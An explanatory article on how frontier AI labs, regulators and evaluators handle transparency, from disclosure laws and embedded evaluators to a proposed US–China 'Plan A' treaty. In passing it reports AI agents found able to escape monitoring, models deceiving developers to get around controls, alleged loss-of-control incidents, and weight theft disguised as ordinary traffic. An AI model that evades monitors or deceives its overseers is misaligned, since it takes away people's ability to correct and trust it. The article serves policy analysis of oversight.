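| Selective publication | Everyone, but only safety work | Capability methods and weights |
| Disclosure laws | The public sees summaries, and a regulator may see more | Most methods, and weights |
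| Embedded evaluators | A few examiners inside the lab | Whatever the lab withholds or redacts |
| Sharing among allied labs | Some competitors | Methods, from everyone outside the group |
| A treaty with a rival state | The rival's government, and perhaps everyone | Weights |

### Publishing safety methods only

If a Chinese lab lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would suffer too. An American lab therefore has a selfish reason to give away a method that prevents this, but not one that only makes models more capable.

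However, some methods improve both safety and capabilities, as RLHF did. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, may do so too. Goodfire, an interpretability company, plans to use its tools at OpenAI to monitor training runs and remove unwanted behaviour, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A tool that shows why a training run is going wrong could help a developer make a more honest model, but it could also save a lot of computing power.

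Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leading lab's rival has a 30% chance of building superintelligence first and, if it did, would have a 20% chance of losing control of it. The leader uses a better safety method, so its own risk of losing control is 10%. The overall risk of disaster is 13%. If the leader publishes the method, the rival's risk of losing control also falls to 10%, but its chance of being first rises to 35% because the method improves its models. The overall risk falls to 10%. A government that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster would still reject publication, because the chance of either outcome rises from 37% to 41.5%.

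Some safety work is also sensitive because it identifies weaknesses in safeguards. CNA reported that METR and Redwood, in their summer pilot at OpenAI, found several ways for AI agents to escape monitoring. A full public account would have helped other labs repair similar systems, but it could also have revealed the weaknesses to attackers or to future models trained on it.

Selective publication also lets the lab decide what counts as safety work. A lab could withhold an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

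### What the law makes labs disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around human oversight. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessment and describe the role of outside evaluators. They don't have to publish their training methods, and they may redact trade secrets if they explain the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets.

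Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These narrow definitions help explain why OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face.

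New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows the Californian law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

European law requires more disclosure about methods, but mostly to officials. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. They must also document their training techniques and main design choices, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office if it asks. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. By signing it, developers of the most capable models agree to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The report includes a general description of the model's architecture and training, and developers publish a summary of it only where that helps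 to assess or reduce the risks. They also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

However, the European duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the market. Most of these duties may not apply to a model that a lab uses only for its own research. California does require reports on such models, but it keeps the reports confidential.

Officials can also go to court. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a good part of these allegations is true, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents.

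### The promise of embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an independent examiner who has nearly the same access to a lab as an employee. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring such evaluators into the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports.

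Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, for embedded evaluation. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) said that the evaluators would be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about how to build and use them, and talk to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

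The choice of Accenture raised doubts about independence. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly but wants governments or a shared fund to pay in the long run. The two companies also run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which other evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits, including METR, that would use their own money. Up to 5 November, the only work on Anthropic that METR had listed since the pledge was a test of one model before its release and reviews of two sections of a risk report, none of which required an employee's level of access.

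Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

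### What OpenAI has allowed so far

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
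| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Depending on the task, the assessors can get source code, training data, monitoring records and saved versions of unfinished models. These terms improve on those of the Hugging Face investigation. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but said they did not meet Altman's pledge. He thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work for OpenAI.

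The assessors' access differs most from an employee's in the limits on conversation. Safety researcher Sydney Von Arx told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantial discussion. On those terms, an employee is unlikely to report a problem that managers are ignoring. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

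Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent evidence. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps office rumours out of public reports, but it also lets OpenAI delay or weaken a true account that rests only on people's memories.

Employees may have another reason to keep quiet. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

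Even perfect access would not solve every problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. An embedded evaluator can partly avoid this difficulty by examining how models behaved in ordinary internal use, as Apollo plans to do.

Embedded evaluators are few and easy for a lab to supervise, which helps protect its secrets. In the summer pilot, OpenAI had staff accompany the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. But evaluators give spies another target. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they got no sensitive information.

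### Sharing among allied labs

Labs can also test one another's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that in August 2025 the two companies published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were sometimes too willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well at resisting attempts to get around their training. Both companies had newer models by the time the results appeared, and neither showed the other how it trained its systems.

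Competitors in a closer alliance could share internal models, safety findings or even training methods. They understand the technology better than almost any auditor, and they would like to catch each other being reckless. But they also share an interest in avoiding strict regulation, so they might be lenient about practices they all use.

Sharing makes leaks more likely too. In the earlier example, a secret that 50 people knew had about a 5% chance of leaking in a year. If three labs of that size share it, 150 people know it and the chance rises to about 14%. The alliance might still benefit overall, because its members would stop repeating one another's work. Wartime contractors who could share secret inventions suffered less from secrecy than other inventors did. But the alliance would not increase public scrutiny, and a rival state would see it as one larger competitor.

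### Plan A and a treaty with China

The most radical proposal would share nearly everything with everyone, including China. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

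The agreement depends on controlling chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote some of the plan, explains how this would work. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory. The two governments would find existing chips by checking sales records and looking for large data centres. By the plan's estimate, they could find 98.5% of them. All of these chips would go to data centres that both governments monitor with equipment that would take one or two years to develop. The governments would set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together.

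Kokotajlo's group calls its preferred rule for research "total research transparency". Roughly, as Cotra puts it, anybody could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. Model weights would stay secret, even from the researchers, along with customers' data and some other sensitive material. Members of the public could pay for computing time in the research data centres and experiment on models still in training.

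To protect the weights, the group would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that rate, a two-terabyte model would take 23 days to leave if a thief had the whole connection. But users would have to bid for space on it, and a copy of everything sent would become public, so the thief would have to disguise the theft as ordinary traffic. Someone who managed to hide stolen data in 1% of the traffic would need more than six years. (Astral Codex Ten says decades, which would require a bigger model or an even smaller leak.)

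### Four ways to run research under a treaty

The group compares total research transparency with three stricter alternatives.

| Arrangement | How it works | Share of methods that would leak | Can the public judge safety claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all research is public | About 67% | Yes |
| Filtered transparency | Research happens inside secure sites, and auditors send out redacted reports | About 47% | Only as far as the redactions allow |
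| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors stay on site and send no information out | About 14% | No |
| A ban on large-scale AI research | Nobody starts a big training run | None, as there are no new methods | There are no new models to judge |

The percentages are very rough guesses, and the group says its members aren't security experts. Total transparency doesn't reach 100% because large datasets and some settings would stay hidden. Filtered transparency does surprisingly badly because researchers still know the methods when they leave work.

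On these figures, filtered transparency would reduce leakage by only 20 percentage points, and the public would lose much of its ability to check whether the systems are safe. Algorithmic security would reduce leakage far more, but outsiders would have to trust auditors who could tell them almost nothing. Researchers would also have to accept something close to confinement, which would make hiring even harder.

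The group accepts that its preferred option gives up most of the protection for algorithmic secrets. It thinks protecting them against a determined state would be extremely difficult anyway, so it would rather both governments limit the discovery of new ones.

### Why a verified slowdown favours openness

Aschenbrenner argues that more dangerous AI calls for more secrecy because it makes a lead more valuable. Plan A removes most of that value. If China learns a better training method, it can't use it to overtake the United States without exceeding the agreed limit in data centres that American inspectors are watching. The remaining danger from leaks comes from hidden projects with few chips. Outside scrutiny also becomes more valuable as AI becomes more capable, because mistakes about it would do more harm.

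Openness would also weaken companies' incentive to take risks in search of secret advantages. For example, letting models reason in a form that people can't read might give a lab an edge, and each lab might do it for fear that the others will. If everyone could see everyone's research, each lab would learn at once whether its competitors were doing this, and any edge would last only until they copied it. Cotra adds that rules would become easier to enforce, because outsiders could see whether a company was following them. An AI with a secret loyalty to its maker would also be much harder to build in full view.

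None of this is a reason for an American lab to publish its methods now. Without inspections and an agreed limit, a Chinese lab could use those methods at full speed. The two governments could also count the chips and install the monitoring equipment before they opened up any research.

### Objections to Plan A

Neither country would have to trust the other under the plan, because each could check the other's chips. China would have an additional reason to sign, since it is behind and an enforced tie is better for it than losing. But the United States would give up a large part of its lead, as Cotra acknowledges, which gives an American government a reason to refuse. In return it would get more time to make AI safe, a trade worth making only if misalignment is a greater danger than Chinese domination.

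The bargain looks worse if the treaty doesn't last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the New START arms treaty ran into trouble in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. If Plan A collapsed, the United States would still have more chips, but it couldn't take back the methods it had published. On Aschenbrenner's figures, it would keep perhaps a threefold advantage from export controls and lose a 10- to 100-fold advantage from secrets. The loss would probably be smaller than that, because Chinese labs are only months behind and many secrets leak anyway. The risk of collapse is still the strongest objection to sharing methods early, and the group's answer is to finish the dangerous work within a decade or two, before the agreement breaks down.

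Hidden projects are the next problem. If methods kept improving as fast as they did between 2012 and 2023, a country that hid 1.5% of its chips could do as much with them as it could have done with all its chips about four years earlier. The group estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to become a decisive threat, partly because the treaty would slow the discovery of better methods. The estimate therefore depends on the two governments being able to hold back research that thousands of outsiders can read and build on.

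In a discussion of the plan on the forum LessWrong, one commenter wanted much stricter limits on publication because researchers might find a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. If they published it, no amount of chip inspection would help. The commenter would let only researchers with security clearances see such work, with Chinese officials present in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. A member of the group replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but was open to the idea if governments had the will and could limit the harm.

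Another commenter pointed out that both governments would still know the efficient method and could run it in secret, so the deal might fail once the method was discovered. The first commenter conceded that this would be very bad and said that the main benefit of restricting publication was delay. A third thought that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make such a sudden discovery unlikely. Work by Gundlach and colleagues gives that view some support but can't rule out an exception.

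Total transparency could also discourage some safety research. A company that knows it can't hide the results may avoid testing its own models for misbehaviour. Outsiders could run the same tests, but they would have to pay for the computing power.

Companies would keep their data centres and could still sell access to their models, but they would lose some of their most valuable property because competitors could copy nearly every method they had paid to develop. The group regards some of this loss as a benefit because it removes a reason to race, but this is unlikely to persuade shareholders. Cotra calls total research transparency "a very tall order" and expects a more limited system that relies on outside auditors. METR is trying to develop such a system, but has only the access that the labs agree to give it.
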